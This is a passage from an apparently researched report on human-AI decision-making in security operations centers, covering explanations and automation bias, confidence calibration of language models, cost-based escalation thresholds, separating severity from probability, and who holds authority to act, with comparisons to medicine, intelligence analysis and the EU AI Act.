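Explanations reduced full checking by about a third, and the differences in how often people used the AI's predictions could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have stopped efficiently, because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents and participants could learn some of their contents without opening them. But each group made only about 276 decisions about wrong predictions, so explanations of the verdict could still have raised the rate of following wrong predictions by ten percentage points.

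How easily people can reach the evidence may matter more than whether they get an explanation. Only three of the 208 participants opened no documents, whereas most people in the earlier experiment with the fictional model Theta never clicked a link. Time matters too. When Warren and colleagues first tried the task without a time limit, people concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers limited each claim to five minutes and changed the question to one about using the AI.

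*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people relied less on the AI when they used the evidence than when they didn't. They may have used the evidence because they were already suspicious, so this doesn't prove that it changed their minds.

Eye tracking can measure checks that involve no clicks. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had 16 hospital staff review an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. When each suggestion came with a short reason, the median share of viewing time they spent on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without reasons. The researchers think the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That may be so, but they didn't score the suggestions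 as right or wrong, so the lost viewing time could have been useful scrutiny or wasted effort.

Explanations can also make people look for longer. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 56 people with clinical training judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. Half could open a card that described where to look on the image and what to look for, without giving a diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between its advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per image, compared with 6.04 times for those without it, and looked at the X-ray for 5.12 seconds rather than 4.26. Participants with the card accepted wrong advice without any recorded check in 31.0% of cases, and those without it did so in 37.5%. The card group also rejected wrong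 advice more often, 56.5% of the time compared with 51.2%, but this difference is too small to show that the extra looking improved their diagnoses.

Rollwagen's participants read reasons for accepting a suggestion, while Han's got directions for inspecting an image. This difference probably explains why attention to the evidence fell in Rollwagen's experiment and rose in Han's, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

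Doctors may look harder at bad advice without getting much from its explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians treating a simulated patient. The screen with the AI's advice drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. A related simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found that unsafe advice led physicians to escalate more decisions, and that junior physicians escalated more often than senior ones. Escalating is a much safer way to stop than closing the investigation, because someone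 else can continue it.

### Time saved in security

Few security studies have measured whether explanations lead analysts to end investigations early, and most record speed or adoption instead. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one tool that cut investigation time by 37% and another that cut report-writing time by 58%. It also warns that adoption figures from the eSentire trial do not directly measure investigation quality.

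The best evidence on analysts' behaviour comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Analysts who used it to triage emails that users had reported as phishing found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The agent's explanations and its ordering of the queue both contributed to the gain in efficiency.

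Malicious emails found per minute is a risky target, because stopping early can raise it. An analyst who finds 10 of 20 malicious emails in 10 minutes scores 1.0, while one who finds 18 of them in an hour scores 0.3. The improvement in accuracy is more reassuring. But the finding about approval concerns "malicious" verdicts, and in triage the "benign" verdicts lead people to stop.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's security operations center, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an AI agent that gathers evidence and drafts reports. During the last four months, other analysts could use the agent on real alerts. They reused its output in more than 90% of closing reports, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The estimate compares recorded times with how long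 analysts said the work took by hand, and there was no control group.

Much of that time had gone into copying values between systems, so saving it could well be efficient. But quicker checks are also a reason to do more of them. Suppose an AI agent cuts each check in the opening example from an hour to six minutes. The analyst should then continue until the chance of an intrusion falls below 0.025%, which takes four clean checks instead of two. The investigation would be more thorough and take 24 minutes instead of two hours. An analyst who read one explanation and closed the ticket would also finish much sooner, so we can't tell a thorough investigation from a careless one by time alone.

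Records of how an analyst examined other explanations, such as a false alarm, would be more useful, but the practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) complained that analysis reports often lack them. A researcher would therefore struggle to learn from old tickets whether AI makes analysts consider fewer alternatives.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Making people search longer doesn't guarantee that they will find a mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested simple methods of scalable oversight, which is meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was, saw an answer from GPT-4 with its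 reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they got 73% to 74% of the questions right on average, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

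Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the search would have found one if the answer were wrong. Suppose a layperson has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong legal answer, and never mistakenly finds one in a right answer. An unsuccessful search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so if the AI had a 25% chance of being wrong, that chance falls to 23%. If the search would have found 80% of flaws, it would fall to about 6%. Some extra confidence was therefore reasonable even when the AI was wrong, and participants did raise their confidence less in those cases. Their mistake seems to have been treating a weak search as a strong one.

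The same applies to an empty log search. Tsegai and colleagues instruct their redesigned triage agent to try other terms and time windows when a search finds little. For one-off events such as a scan, the alert itself may be the only trace, so the lack of related events is not evidence that the alert is benign.

Half of Recchia's participants also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research. The suggestions didn't help and may have done slight harm. Experts thought only 39% of those for wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An AI that recommends an analyst's next search could have the same weakness, since whatever led it to the wrong verdict may also lead it to suggest the wrong place to look.

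Every participant saw the AI's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without it. They were also laypeople working on specialist questions, and an analyst who knows the network has a better chance of finding a contradiction.

Differences in difficulty also make the length of an investigation a poor sign of its quality. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people consulted a language model about exam questions. People sent the model an average of 5.6 messages when their final answer was wrong and 4.5 when it was right. Hard questions probably caused both the longer conversations and the errors. A SOC that compares long and short investigations in its own records will have the same problem.

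### Signals outside the question

An investigation can also end too soon because the AI answered only the question the analyst asked. In June 2026, Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

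Another version of the request told the models to report only the nodule, and none of them ever mentioned the other finding. It's fair to say they were just following instructions in this version, but a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid a warning about a collapsed lung. People also miss things outside the question they are given. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists asked to rule out melanoma missed signs of iron toxicity.

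More capable models did not reliably do better. In a smaller test of 24 cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule, although it produced only nine usable pairs of answers for the ordinary request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%, even when told to report only the nodule. The difference may come from how developers train models to balance following instructions against raising safety concerns. If so, newer models could do better or worse.

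A SOC analyst might ask whether the PowerShell command on the laptop matches the deployment tool. The AI could correctly answer that it does, but omit a new administrator account in the same log. If the analyst then closes the alert, this is an omission error, because the answer is correct and the AI never flagged the account. The analyst would also underestimate the value of another search, because they would have no reason to suspect what it might find.

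Shin added a second model, which received the original case and had to flag any critical finding missing from the first model's report. It caught the omission in all 24 cases and raised three false alerts on 24 similar cases with no dangerous finding. It did much better than Tsegai's agents did when reviewing their own work, but Shin's cases were short texts that plainly stated the missing finding.

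If the same rates held for security alerts, and six of 1,000 alerts judged "benign" were real intrusions, a second model reviewing all 1,000 would flag the six intrusions and about 124 harmless alerts. Each flagged alert would have a 4.6% chance of being an intrusion. By the rule at the start of this section, an hour spent checking a flagged alert would save about 18 hours.

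## Keeping confidence apart from severity

A 4.6% chance of an intrusion can justify an hour's work because a missed intrusion could lead to 500 hours of work. Many security tools combine the chance and the harm into one "risk score" or colour, so an analyst can't tell a near-certain minor problem from an unlikely but severe one.

### One score for two quantities

Suppose a tool scores each alert by multiplying the probability that it is real by its severity on a scale from 0 to 100. An alert about a browser extension that is 80% likely to be malicious but could do little harm (severity 10) scores 8. An alert about an administrator's password that is 8% likely to have been stolen (severity 100) also scores 8. For each alert, the analyst then finds a log entry that is ten times more likely to appear if the alert is real than if it is false.

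| | Browser extension | Administrator's password |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 10 | 100 |
| Probability at first | 80% | 8% |
| Score at first | 8 | 8 |
| Probability after the log entry | 98% | 47% |
| Score after the log entry | 9.8 | 47 |

The same strength of evidence barely changes one score and multiplies the other by almost six. An analyst who sees only the 8 can't know which change applies. The SOC also can't check the score against its records, because a score of 8 doesn't predict how often anything will occur. An analyst who raises the password alert's priority because it concerns an administrator may not realise that the tool has already done so.

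Colours lose even more information, since each covers a range of scores. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix colouring risks by probability and severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The problem is worst when common events are mild and severe ones are rare, as they often are in a SOC. Words can be ambiguous too. An AI explanation that calls the laptop alert "low risk" could mean that an intrusion is unlikely or that one would do little harm. The second meaning would be false for a laptop that can approve payments.

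Multiplying confidence by severity gives the expected harm from closing the alert. Ordering the queue by that product is reasonable if the analyst can also see both numbers.

### The threshold for escalating

An analyst who closes an alert risks missing a real problem, and one who escalates it risks raising a false alarm. If p is the probability that the alert is real, the expected costs are:

expected cost of closing = p × cost of a miss

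expected cost of escalating = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The analyst should escalate when closing has the higher expected cost. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Two alerts show how the rule works. The first is a port scan, in which someone probes a machine to see which services it offers.

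| | Port scan | Suspected credential theft |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is real | 90% | 8% |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a miss | 0.1 | 100 |
| Threshold | 1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 91% | 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1% |
| Expected cost of closing | 0.09 | 8 |
| Expected cost of escalating | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Decision | Close | Escalate |

An analyst who went by probability alone would do the opposite. The port scan is a close call, unlike the credential theft. At a probability of 8%, escalating is right as long as a miss is more than 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the estimate of 100 could be more than eight times too high without changing the decision. Rough estimates are therefore often good enough.

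Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in 1975. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. In triage, B is the harm from a miss and H is the harm from a false alarm, and the formula is the same as the triage one.

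Because B is a net benefit, the cost of a miss should include only harm that escalating could prevent. If an intruder copied the customer database last week, the severity is high, but escalating today may prevent little of the harm. The SOC should also subtract the cost of investigating a real alert from the preventable harm. If the port scan's 0.1 were the whole harm and investigating a real scan also cost 1, escalating would not be worthwhile even if the scan were certain to be real.

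Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the harm twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. A SOC could make a similar mistake by multiplying the probability of data loss by the average loss from a missed intrusion. That average already accounts for most intruders taking nothing, so the SOC would underestimate the expected loss and close too many alerts.

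The formula also assumes that the analyst has to decide now. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their model to cases where a test is available. The extended model has two thresholds, and a doctor should run the test when the probability of disease falls between them. In a SOC, the earlier rule for further checks covers this middle range.

Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they follow in practice. SOC staff may react the same way to a 1% threshold, since 99 of every 100 alerts right at the threshold would be false alarms. Their objection is partly valid when tier 2 analysts are already busy. The threshold should then rise, because each false alarm delays work on a real case in addition to taking up analysts' time.

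### Checking percentages against outcomes

The threshold applies to the probability that an alert is real, but an AI's confidence score often applies to its verdict. The verdict on the laptop was "benign" at 93% confidence. If that figure is calibrated for "benign" verdicts, the chance of an intrusion is 7%, and the analyst should escalate if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm (0.93 ÷ 0.07). If the chance is really 0.6%, as in the earlier worked example, a miss would have to be about 166 times as bad. The SOC therefore needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong.

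To check calibration, the SOC can group past alerts by their stated probability and count how many in each group were real. Here is an invented example with 1,000 alerts.

| Stated probability of an attack | Alerts | Real attacks | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A calibration curve plots the observed frequencies against the stated probabilities, and a perfectly calibrated system would lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of alerts:

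expected calibration error = (0.6 × 5) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × 30) = 6 percentage points

Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a real attack and 0 for a false alarm. Lower scores are better, and this system scores about 0.138.

The simplest correction is to replace each stated probability with the observed frequency, so 5% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 50%. That lowers the Brier score to 0.127. Isotonic regression does much the same but never reverses the order of two alerts. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, a stated 95% becomes 81%. The SOC should test whichever correction it uses on alerts that weren't used to fit it.

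A calibrated system can still be useless for triage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Likewise, if 2% of alerts are malicious, a system that gives every alert a 2% chance of being malicious is perfectly calibrated.

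Low probabilities are hard to check. A SOC that fully investigates 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no intrusions still can't rule out a rate of 1%, which is the threshold for the credential theft. The figures may also be right for the whole company but too low for a smaller group, such as finance laptops, and they may become wrong when attackers change their methods.

People's estimates need the same checks. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 estimates from nearly 2,000 national security officials, who judged how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. These were quick survey answers, so the officials may do better on real cases,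 but a SOC analyst at the end of a shift also has to judge quickly.

### Percentages from language models

When someone asks a language model how confident it is, it generates a number as text, just as it generates the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which advocates a different kind of model, argues that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. The number can still be informative, but finding out how informative requires comparing it with outcomes.

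*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the confidence they expressed was almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Steering requires access to the model's internal workings, which a SOC using a commercial model usually doesn't have.

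Small models are a particular concern because organisations can run them on their own machines to keep sensitive logs private. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Recalibration can lower all those figures to the model's average accuracy, but it can't identify which answers are doubtful.

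*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were overconfident on some sets of questions and underconfident on others. On one easy set, which counted an answer as right if it was within 20 years of the truth, they stated 80.5% confidence on average and were right 92.0% of the time. A correction based on easy alerts could therefore make the stated confidence on hard ones less accurate.

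Models also tend to state round numbers. In the same research, 91.4% of the figures from chat models without step-by-step reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. A model that uses only multiples of 5% can't distinguish a 1% chance of credential theft from a 3% chance. With a threshold of 1%, the decision would depend on whether the model rounded to 0% or 5%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as spatial reasoning and mathematics, including some that nobody could answer without special information. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give an expected score of 0.1875,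 and five models did worse than that.

A score worse than this baseline doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. That is the worst score a perfectly calibrated model can expect, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, must have been badly calibrated. It did worse than Google's older 2.5 models, which is a reason to recheck calibration whenever a vendor updates the model behind a SOC tool.

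None of this research used security alerts, so it can't show what a stated confidence of 93% means in a SOC. Phrases such as "I am certain" are even harder to check because they don't give a figure.

### Simulated analysts and a 9% threshold

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the cost threshold to alerts. They assumed that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or 0.0909. They then used two standard classifiers to estimate the probability that each alert was an attack. Records of network traffic from UNSW-NB15, a public test set for intrusion detection, served as the alerts.

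They compared three ways of presenting the result to an analyst, but no analysts took part. Instead, they assigned each display a fixed rule for escalating:

- With only a verdict, the simulated analyst escalates at a probability of 0.5 or more.
- With uncalibrated confidence, the simulated analyst escalates at 0.7 or more.
- With calibrated confidence and a recommendation based on costs, the simulated analyst escalates at 0.0909 or more.

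| Classifier and display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, verdict only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, uncalibrated confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated with threshold | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, verdict only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, uncalibrated confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
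| Random forest, calibrated with threshold | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that displaying confidence without connecting it to costs leads to more missed attacks. But their simulation is not evidence for this, because the extra misses come from assuming that analysts who see uncalibrated confidence will wait for a confidence of 0.7. Even with that assumption, the random forest missed only 109 more attacks than with the verdict alone, and its total cost was slightly lower.

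Compared with the verdict alone, the third display cut total costs by a factor of about 6 for one classifier and 15 for the other. But it changed both the calibration and the threshold, so the simulation can't separate their effects. Much of the gain probably came from escalating far more alerts. The comparison also omits the simplest policy, escalating everything. UNSW-NB15's two standard files contain 37,000 and 56,000 harmless records, so that policy would have cost one or the other, depending on the file used. The logistic regression's total of 43,256 is slightly worse than the first figure and modestly better than the second.

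Attacks also make up more than half of the records in both files, so frequent escalation looks much better than it would in a SOC where 2% of alerts are malicious.

The third display also has a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, because its classification is uncertain. At a threshold of 0.0909, the system already escalates all of these alerts, so the rule never changes a decision. It could change one only if the threshold were above 0.45, which would mean that a miss was considered less than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. A useful version would cover probabilities just below 0.0909.

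Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a follow-up experiment with 40 participants, 15 of them practitioners, but leave it to future work. The experiment could show whether analysts follow a recommendation to escalate an alert that is 91% likely to be harmless.

### Separate scores for software flaws

Organisations deciding which software flaws to fix first can use separate scores for severity and probability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. According to SANS, a security training organisation, EPSS uses about 1,400 signals, which are updated daily.

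CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, presents EPSS as part of the context that CVSS lacks. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 but an EPSS probability of 0.1% may be able to wait, while one with a score of 6.5 and a 60% probability of exploitation may need fixing today.

Severity alone doesn't narrow the work down much. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* estimates that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more can mean fixing over half of all published flaws, though attackers will exploit only a small fraction of them. The company helped create EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the comparison. It reports that the June 2026 version ranks exploited flaws 23% better than the previous one and is better calibrated.

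The two scores don't fit directly into the threshold formula. EPSS predicts attempts to exploit a flaw anywhere, not a successful attack on one organisation, whose server may not be reachable from the internet. CVSS doesn't measure the size of the loss, so a flaw that scores 10 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one that scores 5. The latest version of CVSS can also adjust its score for whether working attack code exists, and combining that adjusted score with EPSS would count some of the same information twice.

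### Separate fields for security alerts

Some standard formats for security alerts also separate severity from confidence. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which lets tools from different vendors exchange data, has a field for each. Amazon's format for security findings does too, and has another field for how important the affected machine or account is.

Tools that use the same field names may still fill them in differently. In the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, confidence describes how accurate the detection rule is, so two alerts from the same rule could have the same confidence even if the evidence for one is much stronger. The framework requires severity but lets tools omit confidence. It also has an optional field for a combined risk score, and a dashboard that displays only that score again prevents readers from seeing confidence and severity separately.

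### Confidence as the quality of the evidence

US intelligence analysts use "confidence" in a different sense, to mean how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Their current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It gives likelihood terms fixed probability ranges, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 80–95% for "very likely". Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

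On this scale, the port scan is "very likely" and the credential theft is "very unlikely", but the SOC should close the first and escalate the second. Confidence, in ICD 203, describes how well supported an estimate is. The 8% for the credential theft might come from thousands of similar alerts with known outcomes, or it might be a guess because the authentication logs are missing. The threshold formula gives the same result in both cases, but the analyst has more reason to keep looking in the second, since finding the logs could change the estimate a lot.

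Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide this kind of confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it. In their example from 2007, Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, was sure that a building in Syria was part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts, so Hayden gave President Bush the judgment with low confidence, and Bush decided not to attack.

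The US National Intelligence University (NIU) disagrees in a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024. It gives a low-confidence report that one country will "almost certainly" invade another as an example of nonsense. Hayden's briefing came close to that, but it makes sense if his certainty came from general knowledge about Syria and the low confidence came from the lack of specific evidence. Still, NIU is right that certainty and confidence usually go together, because weak evidence is normally a reason to be less certain.

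NIU also found that the 2015 rule had not ended the confusion among analysts and their readers. Agencies still defined confidence levels differently and kept issuing new guidance.

### Whether readers keep the quantities apart

In experiments from 1990, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found that the severity of an event affected the number people attached to a phrase such as "likely". An analyst could therefore read "a possible intrusion" as more probable on the finance director's laptop than on the lobby display, even if the AI gave both the same probability.

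Numbers reduce this ambiguity if people see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several ways of showing 924 people the ranges in ICD 203. Putting the range in brackets after the probability phrase helped much more than making people click or hover to see it.

Research on "confidence" as intelligence analysts use the term is mostly discouraging. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. A lower confidence level should mainly have widened the range of probabilities that readers considered plausible, but it affected the centre of that range more than its width. Both the analysts and the other participants confused confidence with probability.

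Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, found that adding numerical ranges helped people understand probability phrases in reports on military operations but didn't help them interpret confidence levels. In a later experiment with 510 people, explaining why the analyst was uncertain did help, and participants' approval of an operation matched the confidence level better.

Friedman and Zeckhauser got a more encouraging result when they gave 223 national security professionals scenarios such as a hostage rescue and separately varied the probability and the three parts of confidence. Each part had its own effect on how participants judged the decisions.

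The different descriptions probably explain much of the disagreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser's participants read that analysts had "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, whereas Irwin and Mandel's had to interpret labels such as "low confidence". Duke's later result also suggests that people understand a specific reason better than a label. An AI explanation of the credential theft could therefore give an 8% probability, a separate estimate of the harm, and a note that the authentication logs are missing. Nobody appears to have tested such a display on SOC analysts.

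## Deciding who may act

An analyst can decide whether to escalate the credential theft if they know that it is 8% likely, how much harm it could do and which logs are missing. Whether the analyst may lock the administrator out also depends on how much harm the lockout could do, which neither confidence nor severity includes.

Authority to act depends on whether anyone can undo the action, whom it affects and who answers for the result. Suppose a hospital's analyst is 99% sure that an intruder has reached the server that holds patient records, which would be an extremely serious breach. Switching the server off would leave every ward without allergy lists and test results, and the analyst doesn't know which patients are in surgery. Someone who does know should make that decision and answer for it afterwards.

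### Three responses to a stolen password

If the administrator in the credential-theft alert works at this hospital, the analyst could end their session, disable the account or shut down the records system it controls. Allowing the analyst to take these actions is one reasonable way to allocate authority, though no standard prescribes it.

| | End the session | Disable the account | Shut down the records system |
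|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The administrator has to sign in again | The administrator and any software using the account stop working | Every ward switches to paper |
| Time to undo | Minutes | Minutes, once someone notices the mistake | Hours or days |
| Evidence needed | The alert itself, even at 8% | A second, independent sign, such as the administrator denying the sign-in by phone | Direct evidence of an intruder on that system, and a reason to think smaller steps won't contain the attack |
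| Who approves | The SOC manager, through a rule set in advance | The SOC shift lead, plus the clinical manager on call if patient care depends on the account | The executive on call, after consulting the senior clinician on duty |

The first action causes little disruption but offers weak protection, because an intruder who has the password can sign in again. For the second, the analyst should call the number in the staff directory, because an intruder may have changed the number in the account's settings. Before the third, the executive should ask whether the hospital could disconnect the server from the internet and leave the wards connected.

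An action that is easy to reverse can still do lasting harm. Anyone with the right permissions can re-enable an account in seconds, but that doesn't help a patient who received the wrong drug while a doctor was locked out. The analyst therefore needs to know what people use the account for, which a security alert may not include.

SOCs usually write such rules into playbooks, their procedures for particular types of alert. NIST's 2012 guide to incident handling advised organisations to define the response team's authority in advance, including its authority to disconnect equipment, and to weigh the damage from an attack against the loss of services. It also warned that some attacks do more harm once someone tries to contain them. The guide, which NIST replaced in 2025, didn't specify who must approve a shutdown, so organisations normally decide for themselves whether to reserve a containment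 step for a manager.

### Management attention in SSVC

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a scheme for deciding how urgently to deal with a software flaw. The version from CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, has four outcomes.

| Outcome | Whose attention it requires | When to fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Track | No management level specified | Within standard timelines |
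| Track* | No management level specified, but the flaw may need closer monitoring | Within standard timelines |
| Attend | Supervisors | Sooner than standard timelines |
| Act | Supervisors and leaders | As soon as possible |

The analyst assesses whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the affected systems matter to essential work and public well-being. Only four of the 36 possible combinations of answers lead to Act, the decision that involves an organisation's leaders, and all four require evidence of active exploitation. If nobody has exploited a flaw, it reaches only Attend, even with the worst possible answers to every other question. A flaw that attackers are certainly exploiting can still stay at Track if it gives them limited control, is hard to automate and affects unimportant systems.

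CISA's ratings set how much attention a flaw should get, but they don't authorize anyone to fix it. When a flaw is rated Act, CISA expects internal groups to meet, agree on a response and carry it out, without naming who may take a server offline to install the fix. Its guide tells analysts to record whether a fix would need exceptional downtime, although this never changes the rating. A flaw in a hospital's records system could therefore be rated Act while the repair still needed a clinical manager's approval.

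SSVC also has no "unknown" answer. When analysts don't know, they choose the most reasonable assumption, so a manager who sees only the outcome can't tell which answers are based on evidence. The scheme works best when analysts apply priorities that leaders have already agreed on, which is how CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the analyst's role.

### Reordering a queue of scans

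US rules separate radiology software that affects the order in which doctors read scans from software that helps with diagnosis. Software in the first category notifies clinicians of scans that may be urgent. Under the official definition, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, it doesn't point to a location on the image or remove cases from the reading queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every case. Software in the second category assesses whether a lesion looks like cancer. The clinician still makes the decisions about diagnosis and treatment, according to *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

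A SOC could adopt the same limit by letting an AI reorder alerts but not close them. The protection would be weaker than in radiology, where radiologists normally read every scan eventually, so a wrong ranking causes a delay. If a SOC has too few analysts to get through its queue, they may never see an alert that the AI wrongly ranks near the bottom.

Delay can be serious in radiology as well. If software moves ten scans to the front and each takes five minutes to read, an urgent scan that it missed waits up to 50 minutes longer. The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires manufacturers to report how well their software triages, and gives faster review of the prioritised images as an example. That measures how much sooner flagged scans are reviewed, but not how much longer the others wait. Manufacturers must also report the algorithm's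 accuracy and break it down by factors such as disease stage, which could reveal the kinds of urgent scan it tends to miss.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias.

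Overseers must be able to reject an output, but Article 14 doesn't generally require them to approve each one. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

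None of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

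Many SOC tools will probably remain outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes an AI that looks for intrusions on an energy grid's networks and alerts security staff, and classes it as not high-risk. That AI operates separately from the equipment that runs the grid, so the example doesn't settle the status of a tool that could shut equipment down by itself. By contrast, the Commission's *Essential Services* classes software that prioritises patients in emergency departments as high-risk.

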